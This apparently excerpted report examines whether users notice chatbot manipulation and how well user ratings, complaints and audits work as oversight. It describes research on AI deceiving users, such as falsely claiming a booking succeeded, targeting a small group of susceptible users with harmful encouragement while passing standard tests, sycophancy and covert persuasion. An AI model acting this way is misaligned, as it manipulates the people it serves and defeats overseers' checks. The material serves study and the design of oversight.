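Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If 60 of the 100 people with the selling chatbot feel manipulated, and 20 of the 100 with the neutral one do, then

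> d′ = z(60%) − z(20%) = 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09

A d′ of zero would mean users could not tell the two chatbots apart. At 1.09, a randomly chosen user of the selling chatbot would be more suspicious than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 78% of the time.

Now suppose a newspaper story makes everyone warier, so that 80 people accuse the selling chatbot and 40 accuse the neutral one. The hit rate is higher, but d′ is still 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. People have become quicker to accuse chatbots but no better at telling the selling one from the neutral one.

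Few real figures exist. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of participants called the slanted chatbots biased and 15% called the neutral ones biased. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, which measures how well people recognised a political slant, not whether they knew that their own views had moved.

No experiment can calculate exactly how often people correctly recognise that a chatbot has influenced them, because nobody can observe how much of the change in one person's beliefs the chatbot caused. Researchers have to compare the user's judgement about being influenced with the overall change in their beliefs instead.

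### Summaries of product reviews

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured both the perceived and actual influence of the AI-written summaries that Amazon shows above customer reviews. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants first read each product's description. Half then saw the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. After each step, they rated the product and their willingness to buy it on five-point scales.

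The reviews were real, but the researchers edited Amazon's summaries to create a favourable and an unfavourable version of each. For example, praise for a camera's fast autofocus became a complaint that it was slow. Every participant saw all four combinations of favourable and unfavourable summaries and reviews. The researchers measured each source's influence as the change in a participant's rating immediately after reading it.

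Summaries moved people's opinions of a product by an average of 0.64 points in the direction of the summary. After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They preferred the reviews, with one writing, "I listen to people over AI." The reviews had an average rank of 1.33, compared with 2.36 for the summary.

The rankings were only loosely related to influence. Participants tended to rank a source higher the more it had moved their rating, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.25 for summaries and 0.22 for reviews. When Wang and colleagues compared the two sources directly, participants had ranked the more influential one higher in 66% to 67% of cases. Most errors underrated the summary, which was the stronger influence in 27% to 28% of cases, but which participants ranked above the reviews in only 15.6%.

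A success rate of two in three is poor evidence of self-knowledge by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, under which a self-report has to beat an outsider's guess. If the summary was the stronger influence in only 28% of cases, an outsider who always named the reviews could have been right up to 72% of the time.

The percentages are also inconsistent. Participants wrongly favoured the reviews in about 28% of cases, which would account for every case in which the summary was the stronger influence. They would then never have correctly ranked the summary first, but the other figures imply that they sometimes did. The paper therefore supports the general claim that people underrated the summaries, but it does not provide a reliable hit rate.

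Participants may have overlooked the order of the summary and reviews on the page. A summary changed opinions by about half a point more when it came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had a similar effect in either position. Shoppers in the stocking study also failed to mention position. Wang and colleagues did not ask about order, so the parallel is only suggestive.

The researchers describe the result as unrecognised reliance on AI, but participants ranked how helpful the summaries and reviews were, which is different from estimating how much each influenced them. A participant could form a first impression from a summary and then sensibly judge the reviews more useful because they contained details she could check. The researchers also didn't ask anyone about manipulation, though half of the summaries misrepresented the reviews beside them.

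### Self-rated influence

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 American participants each judged 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions from a Reddit debating forum. They marked their belief in each statement on a slider from 0 to 100, read a short reply from an AI, and marked their belief again. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI had influenced their final decision.

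The replies varied randomly in detail and tone. Some hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", some stated the facts plainly, and some added expressions of certainty. The AI was always right on factual claims, though participants did not know this. It took the participant's side on opinions half the time.

| Type of statement or reply | Average shift towards the AI's position | Average self-rated influence |
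|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 15.4 | 66.6 |
| Opinions | 10.9 | 54.5 |
| Hesitant tone | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Plain tone | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Assertive tone | 13.2 | 61.9 |

Average self-rated influence broadly matches the average shift in people's judgements when groups are compared. People shifted more on facts than on opinions and rated themselves as more influenced, and the three tones rank in the same order on both measures. The two measures match less closely in the researchers' regression model, which adjusts for other differences between the judgements. Among replies with little detail, a plain tone added an estimated 5.8 points to the shift and 3.5 to self-rated influence, compared with a hesitant tone. An assertive tone added only 3.4 points to the shift but 6.0 to self-rated influence. An assertive tone may therefore make people feel more influenced than they were, although Wu and colleagues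 did not test that difference.

The gap was much larger when the AI took the other side. The shift differed by about 25 points depending on whether participants thought the AI agreed or disagreed with them, while self-rated influence differed by only about 4 points. The paper's wording and statistics conflict on the direction of the 4-point difference. Participants may still have judged themselves accurately, because someone who is already 90% sure of a claim has little room to move when the AI confirms it, but might still have relied on the AI for the final answer.

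After each reply, participants had to say which side the AI took, and they got this wrong in 712 cases, almost one in ten. Mistakes were more common among people who started out unsure of their opinion. Participants who misidentified the AI's side were more likely to move away from its actual position, and could sincerely report that it had influenced them while the researchers recorded a shift in the opposite direction.

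The study collected about 7,300 pairs of self-rated influence and measured shift. Wu and colleagues compare the two only by condition and do not report how strongly they correlate across individual judgements. That correlation would probably overstate how well everyday users can tell when they have been influenced, because the slider showed participants their earlier answers, whereas everyday users have to rely on memory.

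### The PUPPET conversations

The best available data on manipulation itself are PUPPET, Shen and colleagues' collection of 1,035 conversations from the experiment behind Dana's story. Alongside the belief ratings, participants answered on a seven-point scale "how manipulative do you think the conversational partner was". They were told that this meant pushing them towards a hidden incentive, so their answers are close to a measure of perceived manipulation as defined here. Participants also rated whether the chatbot had pushed them towards a harmful or a beneficial decision.

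PUPPET contains both numbers needed to answer the central question, but neither the paper nor its appendices reports the correlation between them. Shen and colleagues promised to release the dataset, which would let others calculate it.

Correlating perceived manipulation with belief change across all 1,035 people in PUPPET could produce a positive result even if nobody had any insight into their own beliefs. Chatbots with harmful hidden aims shifted beliefs more than those with benevolent ones. If they also sounded pushier, their users would score higher on both measures, and the correlation would reflect which chatbot people had. Calculating it separately for each version of the chatbot would remove that problem. Because PUPPET also includes neutral chatbots, comparing the versions could give a d′ for how well people detect an attempt to manipulate them.

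The correlation may be low however perceptive people are, because ratings can change a lot without manipulation. Among the 175 people whose neutral chatbot knew their personal profile, ratings fell by an average of only 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 23.3. Among the 170 whose neutral chatbot did not have the profile, ratings rose by an average of 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 20.5. Many people's ratings therefore moved substantially even though the chatbot had no hidden aim, perhaps because they had learned something or placed the slider carelessly. A user whose rating moved 20 points would still have been right to report no manipulation.

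### Do outside judges do better?

Someone who reads the transcript can't see Dana's thoughts, but also has no stake in believing she was objective. Shen and colleagues tested several automated judges that read transcripts in this way. Scores from existing detectors of manipulative language correlated with the size of the belief shift at between −0.05 and 0.04, except for the persuasiveness rating, which correlated at 0.137.

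The researchers then had four language models predict each participant's final rating from the conversation, the statement and the participant's starting rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change in rating ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Adding the participant's age, income, personality scores and other details did not consistently improve the predictions.

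Models that look for belief change scored three times as high as models that look for manipulation, but the two tests differ. The detectors' scores were compared with the *size* of the change, while the predictors also had to get its direction right. This matters little, since the persuasiveness rating scored even lower (0.095) when direction counted. The starting rating matters more. A person who starts at 95 can hardly go up, and extreme first answers tend to regress to the mean. A model could use both facts to predict the change without reading the conversation, and the paper does not report how well the starting rating alone predicts it.

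The prediction errors were also large. Ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points, so predicting no change for anyone would have missed by 15.7 points on average. GPT-4o, the best model, missed by 14.3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 did slightly worse than predicting no change. These models are old, and current ones might do better.

Akbulut and colleagues measured attempts at manipulation by looking for eight cues, including false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and appeals to guilt or fear. A language model counted the cues in the conversations about public policy, after the team had checked its judgements against 5,401 human annotations. The study measured actions as well as beliefs. For example, participants could sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a campaign group, though neither the petition nor the group was real.

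Frequent cues did not consistently predict success. Telling the chatbot to use them had no reliable effect on beliefs, or on petitions or donations about public policy. With the same instruction, more people became firmer in their existing leanings on investments, and more people reversed their preferences between health supplements. But nobody counted how many cues the chatbot used in those two subjects.

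Individual cues in the policy conversations pointed in different directions:

| Cue in the conversation | Association with belief change | Association with petitions and donations |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to fear or guilt | Less change | None detected |
| Disparaging other groups | More change | None detected |
| Sowing doubt about the user's surroundings, such as institutions or information sources | More change | None detected |

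People may recognise appeals to fear and guilt as tactics and discount them, as the theory of persuasion knowledge would predict. But the chatbot may also have used these appeals when a participant was already resisting. The data cannot separate these explanations because the researchers did not assign individual cues at random.

This result makes complaints harder to interpret, because a user could quote an appeal to guilt as evidence of manipulation, yet in these conversations such appeals were associated with less belief change. Reporting them would still be worthwhile, because Akbulut and colleagues regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm even when it fails.

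None of these studies gave the outside judge and the user the same task. To find out whether users know something that can't be learned from the transcript, researchers would have to predict belief shifts from the transcript and starting rating alone, then add the user's account and check whether the predictions improved.

### How measurement error hides a match

Weak correlations can result from weak measures as well as from poor self-knowledge. The *reliability* of a measure is the correlation one would expect between two separate uses of it on the same people, if nothing had really changed. A perfect ruler has a reliability of 1. A slider that people place somewhat carelessly has less. Errors of this kind blur a relationship, an effect called *attenuation*:

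> observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between perceived manipulation and belief shift is 0.5, the reliability of the shift is 0.4 and that of the manipulation question is 0.6. Then

> observed r = 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.5 × 0.49 ≈ 0.24

Half of the relationship has disappeared. A larger sample would not bring it back, because it would only estimate the 0.24 more precisely.

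A reliability of 0.4 is plausible for belief shift because it is the difference between two slider ratings. Subtraction removes the person's stable opinion, which is most of what the ratings have in common, and leaves the errors of both. If each rating has a reliability of 0.80, the two correlate at 0.67, and their spreads are equal, the reliability of the difference is (0.80 − 0.67) ÷ (1 − 0.67), or about 0.4. Asking several questions about each belief instead of one would make the measure more reliable.

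The formula can also estimate a true correlation from an observed one. Dividing the review study's observed correlations of roughly 0.23 by 0.49 gives a true correlation of about 0.47. If both measures had reliabilities of 0.8, the estimate would be 0.29. Both estimates are rough because the formula fits rankings of three items poorly and nobody has measured the reliabilities.

Attenuation cannot explain every disappointing result. It shrinks a true correlation but cannot turn a positive one negative. The explanation also depends on the errors in the two measures being unrelated, and they may not be. For example, a participant who sees that she has just moved a slider by 30 points may report being influenced to avoid looking inconsistent, which would raise the observed correlation.

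### How close is the match?

| Study | What people judged | What they were compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, review summaries, 278 people | Which source was more helpful | Change in product ratings after each source | Correlations of 0.22 to 0.25; people underrated the AI summary |
| Wu and colleagues, 304 people | How much the AI influenced their decision | Shift towards the AI's position | Averages mostly in the same order; no individual correlation reported |
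| Shen and colleagues, 1,035 people | How manipulative the chatbot was | Belief shift | Both measured; no correlation reported |
| Akbulut and colleagues, 10,101 people | Nothing; a language model counted manipulative cues | Changes in belief and behaviour | Some cues went with more belief change, others with less |
| Velez and colleagues, 3,160 people | Whether the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade | Attitudes compared with a control group | Averages in the same order |
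| Fisher and colleagues, 299 people | Whether the chatbot was biased | Which version they had used | d′ of about 1.1 |

The evidence does not support a percentage for how often perceived manipulation matches real influence. People's sense of which source helped them most probably correlates positively with actual influence, and the correlation might be between 0.3 and 0.5 after allowing for measurement error. Even at 0.5, using that sense to guess which of two people was influenced more would give the wrong answer a third of the time. It is unclear whether perceived manipulation correlates positively with influence at all, since people who notice an attempt may be the ones who resist it.

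People may be better at recognising a slanted chatbot than at judging how it influenced them. A d′ of 1.1 means that, in a pair of users where only one had a slanted chatbot, that user would be the more suspicious about 78 times in 100. The review study's correlations correspond to about 58 in 100 for judging influence. These figures come from different tasks and one experiment each, so the gap could easily shrink in a study that asked the same people both questions.

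## User reports as a means of oversight

The companies and authorities that oversee chatbots rely partly on users' ratings, flags and complaints to find and correct harmful behaviour. This *user-report-based oversight* costs little and covers millions of conversations that no tester would think to try. But it can find only what users notice and report, and people are poor judges of how far a chatbot has influenced them.

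### Where reports go

| Channel | What people provide | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | One click | The developer, to train models, compare versions and watch for problems |
| Preference ratings | A choice between two replies, often by paid raters | The developer, to train a *preference model*, which predicts what people will like and scores replies during training |
| In-app flags | A report that a reply is harmful or wrong, sometimes with a reason | The developer's staff |
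| Complaints to regulators | A description of a suspected breach of the law | A national authority or the EU's AI Office |
| Incident databases | Accounts of harm, many of them from news reports | Researchers and anyone else who looks |

Reports from the first three channels stay inside the company, so outsiders see the results only when the company publishes them. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, has done so. For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), its researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Incident databases are public but much smaller. Shi and colleagues based their list of dark patterns on 482 chatbot incidents from two of them, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC.

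European law gives people a way to complain outside the company. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a *market surveillance authority*, a public body that checks products already on sale. The responsible authority depends on who built the chatbot. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the AI Office handles complaints about systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT is one such system. The office also covers AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities deal with most other systems. If Dana's company uses another developer's model, she would have to complain to a national authority.

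### The argument for relying on reports

The case for this kind of oversight has four premises:

1. People notice when a chatbot manipulates them.
2. People who notice report it.
3. Their reports identify the cause.
4. The company or regulator acts on the reports in a way that corrects the problem.

None of these has to hold for everyone. If a chatbot manipulates a million people, and one in ten notices, and one in a hundred of those complains, the company still receives 1,000 complaints. That could be plenty if they stand out from all the other complaints and the people who notice are experiencing the same thing as the people who don't.

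### Do affected users notice?

The best evidence from real conversations comes from Sharma and colleagues. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that relatives are spying on them, declare a partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word. Disempowerment potential is a broader category than attempted manipulation, since the user may simply have asked for the message. But it includes a lot of sycophancy, which was the most common way Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality.

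A language model rated each conversation on a scale from none to severe, and more than 95% of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the model found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076%. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

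Among the conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of risk. If users had found these exchanges manipulative or unpleasant, the share should have been lower.

Ratings fell in only some of the cases where harm seemed to have occurred. The share of thumbs up was above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted, or judged something, against their own values. The researchers often identified cases of the second kind by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", so low ratings were almost guaranteed. Users who still hold a false belief, for example that their relatives are spying on them, have no such regret and no reason to complain.

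The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and the ratings applied to whole conversations, so a user may have liked one part and disliked another. The pattern was consistent across topics, so differences in topic do not explain it. The result also agrees with experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred replies that took their side.

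### Do people who notice report it?

There is less evidence on this premise. Some people, including some Copilot users, notice a commercial aim and don't mind it. Others realise only after the conversation has ended. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who later regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so, which is one reason they treat their counts of actual harm as minimums.

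Effort can also deter people from reporting. A thumbs-down takes a second, but a complaint to the AI Office requires a name, contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the suspected breach. Someone embarrassed about taking a chatbot's advice on their marriage may not want to disclose it in a complaint.

Because only some users give ratings, a change in the ratings can also mislead. Disempowerment potential became more common in Claude's rated conversations during 2025, especially from about June. The chatbot may have changed, but Sharma and colleagues could not rule out other explanations. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have sent fewer ratings about those, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the total.

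### Do reports identify the cause?

A thumbs-down shows that a user was unhappy but not why, and written complaints often rest on mistaken theories about how chatbots work. Even professionals can identify the wrong problem. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But some were more worried about the change in its tone and style, and the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing.

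Unfounded suspicion can also fill user reports with false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of 100,000 conversations contain a manipulation attempt, and that users flag half of those and 10% of the rest. They would flag 500 conversations correctly and 9,900 wrongly.

- Of the 1,000 manipulative conversations, users flag 500.
- Of the 99,000 others, users flag 9,900.
- Only 500 of the 10,400 flags are correct, or about 4.8%.

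These users are fairly perceptive, since they are five times as likely to flag a manipulative conversation as an honest one. Most of their flags are wrong because honest conversations are so much more common. In general,

> share of flags that are correct = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of conversations that are manipulative, h is the hit rate of users' flags and f is their false-alarm rate.

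| Change to the example | Correct flags | All flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 10,400 | 4.8% |
| Users flag 90% of manipulative conversations | 900 | 10,800 | 8.3% |
| Users flag only 1% of honest conversations | 500 | 1,490 | 33.6% |
| 10% of conversations are manipulative | 5,000 | 14,000 | 35.7% |
| 0.1% of conversations are manipulative | 50 | 10,040 | 0.5% |
| Users flag 54% of manipulative and 15% of honest conversations | 540 | 15,390 | 3.5% |

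The last row uses rates from the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, whose participants answered a direct question about bias. Users who have to find a button would probably flag far fewer conversations of both kinds, and the result depends on which rate falls more. In this example, reducing false flags helps much more than making users more alert, which hardly helps even if they then catch nearly every attempt.

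A flag that is right 4.8% of the time is still useful for deciding what to read. A reviewer who opened 1,000 flagged conversations would find about 48 manipulative ones, compared with 10 in a random sample of the same size. The total number of flags is a less useful guide to how common manipulation is. If an update doubled the manipulation rate to 2%, the total would rise from 10,400 to 10,800. It would rise almost as much if a newspaper story made users slightly warier and they flagged 10.4% of honest conversations instead of 10%.

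The reviewer never sees the other 500 manipulative conversations. If people who notice an attempt are also better at resisting it, these are the conversations where manipulation worked best.

### What companies do with ratings

A company that trains its model on user ratings is acting on user reports, but this can make manipulation worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process.

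In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage urges such as taking drugs, because the users who asked about those urges rewarded it for doing so.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to identify the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged only them. It also did so when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible. User reports would help little here, because the susceptible users are pleased and the other 98% have nothing to report.

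Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

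These users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The study shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial chatbots.

Five months later, OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. User feedback, used as a training signal, had probably helped to make the model sycophantic. It also helped the update pass testing, because the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests looked good too, though none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company weighed these results against its expert testers' unease and launched the update.

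User feedback helped expose the mistake. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, including what users were saying, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

This account comes from the company and does not show how much users' complaints contributed compared with other signals. But it suggests that reports can work quickly when a change is sudden and obvious. Many users knew how ChatGPT had sounded a week earlier. They would have had no such comparison if it had always flattered them, or if the flattery had increased a little with each update.

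In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would let behavioural problems block a launch even when user tests looked good.

Williams and colleagues found that models singled out susceptible users, whereas the update made ChatGPT more agreeable in general, and OpenAI did not report any such targeting. In both cases, training rewarded what pleased people at the time.

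Preference models do not clearly solve this. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. Users' ratings suggest that they like disempowering exchanges. The preference model did not favour such replies, but it did not screen them out either.

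Scores of this kind may even favour hidden persuasion over open persuasion. After their field experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of 437 conversations and compared replies written under the covert and overt instructions. A model that predicts users' preferences scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher, perhaps because they were more likely to answer what the person had asked. A developer that relied on such scores would still have little reason to prefer open persuasion.

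### What regulators do with complaints

Authorities must take complaints under Article 85 into account in their market surveillance, but the article does not require them to investigate each one. A complaint about manipulation also has to meet the strict harm requirement in Article 5(1)(a), and the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* does not cover breaches of other EU laws or national laws. If the hidden commission in Dana's case broke consumer law, she would have to report that breach elsewhere.

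Some people may have no authority to complain to. In early August 2026, Denmark had still not appointed its national supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Companies' own legal forms may not help either. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* takes requests for technical documentation and copyright complaints, directs security reports to another address, and does not mention manipulation.

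The AI Office's complaints page was last updated on 31 July 2026, so the system is too new to judge by results. Regulators may also use complaints differently from companies. One well-documented complaint could be enough for an authority to request the chatbot's instructions, which the user could never have seen, even if the authority does not know how many people the chatbot manipulated.

### What users are good at finding

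Defenders of user reports can accept most of this and still value reports for revealing problems that nobody was looking for. On this view, reports were never meant to measure influence, and one good report can reveal a problem even if thousands of others are mistaken.

Users can sometimes uncover bias in a system by testing it together, a practice that Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos and colleagues named *everyday algorithm auditing* in 2021. In one of their examples, Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. They posted test images and compared results. Twitter later found a bias in its own tests and largely stopped cropping photos this way. The users succeeded partly because anyone could repeat the test. A user who suspects a chatbot of steering can share a prompt for others to try, but those people may get different replies,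 especially if the chatbot draws on what it remembers about each person.

Shi and colleagues' list of dark patterns also supports this. They started with patterns from earlier research, and reading incident reports led them to add six of the final eleven, including chatbots that posed as licensed professionals and chatbots that suddenly asked intimate questions. People had already been encountering these patterns before the researchers listed them. However, many of the incidents came from journalists, regulators and lawsuits, so the additions cannot be credited to ordinary users alone.

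Users are also well placed to report harms that become clear in hindsight. For example, if a user sends an ex-partner a message that Claude wrote, only the user knows how it turned out. Users can also notice blatant tactics. Most participants in Shi and colleagues' study recognised them, including a false claim to hold a counselling licence. Reports therefore work best for overt pressure, visible consequences and sudden changes. They work much less well when a chatbot steadily agrees with someone or leaves out an option the user has never heard of.

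### Checks that do not rely on noticing

Other methods can fill some of these gaps. The table shows what each might reveal about Dana's chatbot.

| Method | What it might find | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | People who get the sales instruction end up rating paid apps higher than people who don't | Large effects on a few people |
| Repeated test prompts | The chatbot keeps recommending paid apps and never mentions a free one | Behaviour that appears only with certain users |
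| Delayed follow-up | A month later, Dana regrets buying the app | False beliefs that she still holds |
| Outside audit | The sales instruction and the commission agreement | Steering that training produced without any instruction |

*Randomised comparisons* are the only method here that directly measures the belief effect. Companies already run them. OpenAI ran one on the GPT-4o update, but it measured whether people liked and used the model. OpenAI could also have asked participants whether they had become more certain that they were right in a quarrel. Velez and colleagues' comparison detected an average effect of 0.034 SD, which is too small for any participant to have noticed and reported.

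An average can hide harm to a minority, though. Suppose a chatbot shifts the beliefs of 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 0.02 SD, too small for an experiment of that size to detect reliably. A company would have to identify the susceptible group in advance and study it separately.

*Repeated test prompts* measure what the chatbot writes rather than how people react. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send chatbots the same prompts over time and look for replies that become more political. Their covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. At that rate, an auditor would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one such remark in 20 similar conversations, and about a 97% chance in 100. A single remark would prove little, since an ordinary chatbot might also mention the policy, so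 the auditor would need to compare the replies with those from an earlier version or another chatbot.

Test prompts can miss manipulation if they lack the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues gave public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which lacked these cues, to the model that targeted 2% of users, and it scored no worse than before the harmful training. Auditors could pose as many kinds of user, including lonely or dependent ones, but they would have to guess which details matter. They also need a good way to judge the replies, because automated detectors of manipulative wording do little to predict whose beliefs will change. The language models that Williams and colleagues used as judges recognised blatant encouragement of harmful behaviour but often missed subtler steering.

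*Delayed follow-up* gives users time to find out how the advice worked. A company could ask a sample of users, some weeks after a conversation, whether they would still give it a thumbs up. This would catch some of the regret that Sharma and colleagues found, including among people who never went back to complain, but would miss anyone who still believes a false claim and is grateful for it. To detect those cases, the company would have to ask users what they now believe or what they did, and compare their answers with those of people who used a different version of the chatbot.

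*Outside audits* can examine evidence that users lack. An auditor with access to system prompts, training signals and commercial agreements can look directly for a hidden aim. *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot subject to the stricter tier of the EU's Digital Services Act in August 2026. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). Services in this tier must assess the risks they pose to society and undergo a yearly independent audit. Whether these audits reveal manipulation will depend on what the auditors ask to see, and a smaller company like Dana's would not face them.

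Employees may know about a hidden aim without any audit. The person who wrote the sales instruction, for example, would know that someone was paying for the recommendation, which Dana could only suspect. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to certain AI providers report violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

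## Designing chatbots so that influence is visible

Audits and randomised comparisons work around what users fail to notice. A designer could instead try to help users notice more. Dana's chatbot might display any of these notices, each more specific than the one before:

- You are talking with an AI.
- Companies can instruct chatbots to persuade people.
- The company behind this chatbot has told it to recommend paid apps.
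- This reply praises your breathing exercise and then makes it sound half-hearted.

All four assume that people who know about an influence can resist it. Researchers have tested something similar to each, and the effects on belief range from undetectable to a reduction of more than three quarters. Specificity explains only part of this variation.

### Labels that identify an AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. About 95% of the readers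 who saw the AI label believed it, but their support rose about as much as that of readers who saw no label, with a plausible difference of at most about two points in either direction.

Labeling a live chatbot also did not make it less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in Britain discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of an unnamed campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw the European Commission's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. The label did not make people feel more manipulated either.

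Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but it gave them little new information. In every group, 98% or 99% of people said they had been talking with an AI chatbot, and 30% of those without a label wrongly remembered seeing one.

An AI label can matter more to people who would otherwise think they were talking with a human. In the COVID-19 debates run by Ballot and colleagues, the same chatbot was nearly twice as persuasive when participants believed it was human. Dana never believed she was talking with a person, so a label would not help her.

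### Warnings about sycophancy

Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and the others saw one of three banners. The table shows the difference between each banner and no banner in standard deviations.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Perceived objectivity | Feeling of being in the right | Wish to repair the conflict |
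|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI, not human | Under 0.08 either way | Under 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two sycophancy warnings reliably lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was, and their willingness to use it again. Neither warning reliably changed how much people felt they were in the right or wanted to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence.

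Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 and feeling right fell by 0.09, so the two effects were similar in size, although only the first was statistically reliable. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20 in feeling right, so we can't rule out a useful effect there. For the wish to repair the conflict, the longest warning's plausible benefit was at most 0.09. The warnings had weak effects on every measure, and the evidence that they failed is strongest for the wish to repair the conflict.

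Because everyone in the experiment used the sycophantic chatbot, the researchers had no comparison group and could not measure how much influence the warnings could have removed.

### Warnings about persuasion

A warning about motives worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The general warning explained that language models make honest mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each participant's starting position, or in a random direction if that position was near the middle of the scale.

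The general warning reduced attitude change by about 46%. In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but the extra detail made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be chance.

The percentage is uncertain. When the results are averaged in points, the warnings removed about 2.1 of the 8.4-point average change seen without a warning, so the reduction might be nearer a quarter. The two methods of averaging probably weight the topics differently. But some of the 8.4 points may be regression to the mean, because the chatbot mostly argued against people's first answers. A warning can't remove that part, so it may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than of the measured change.

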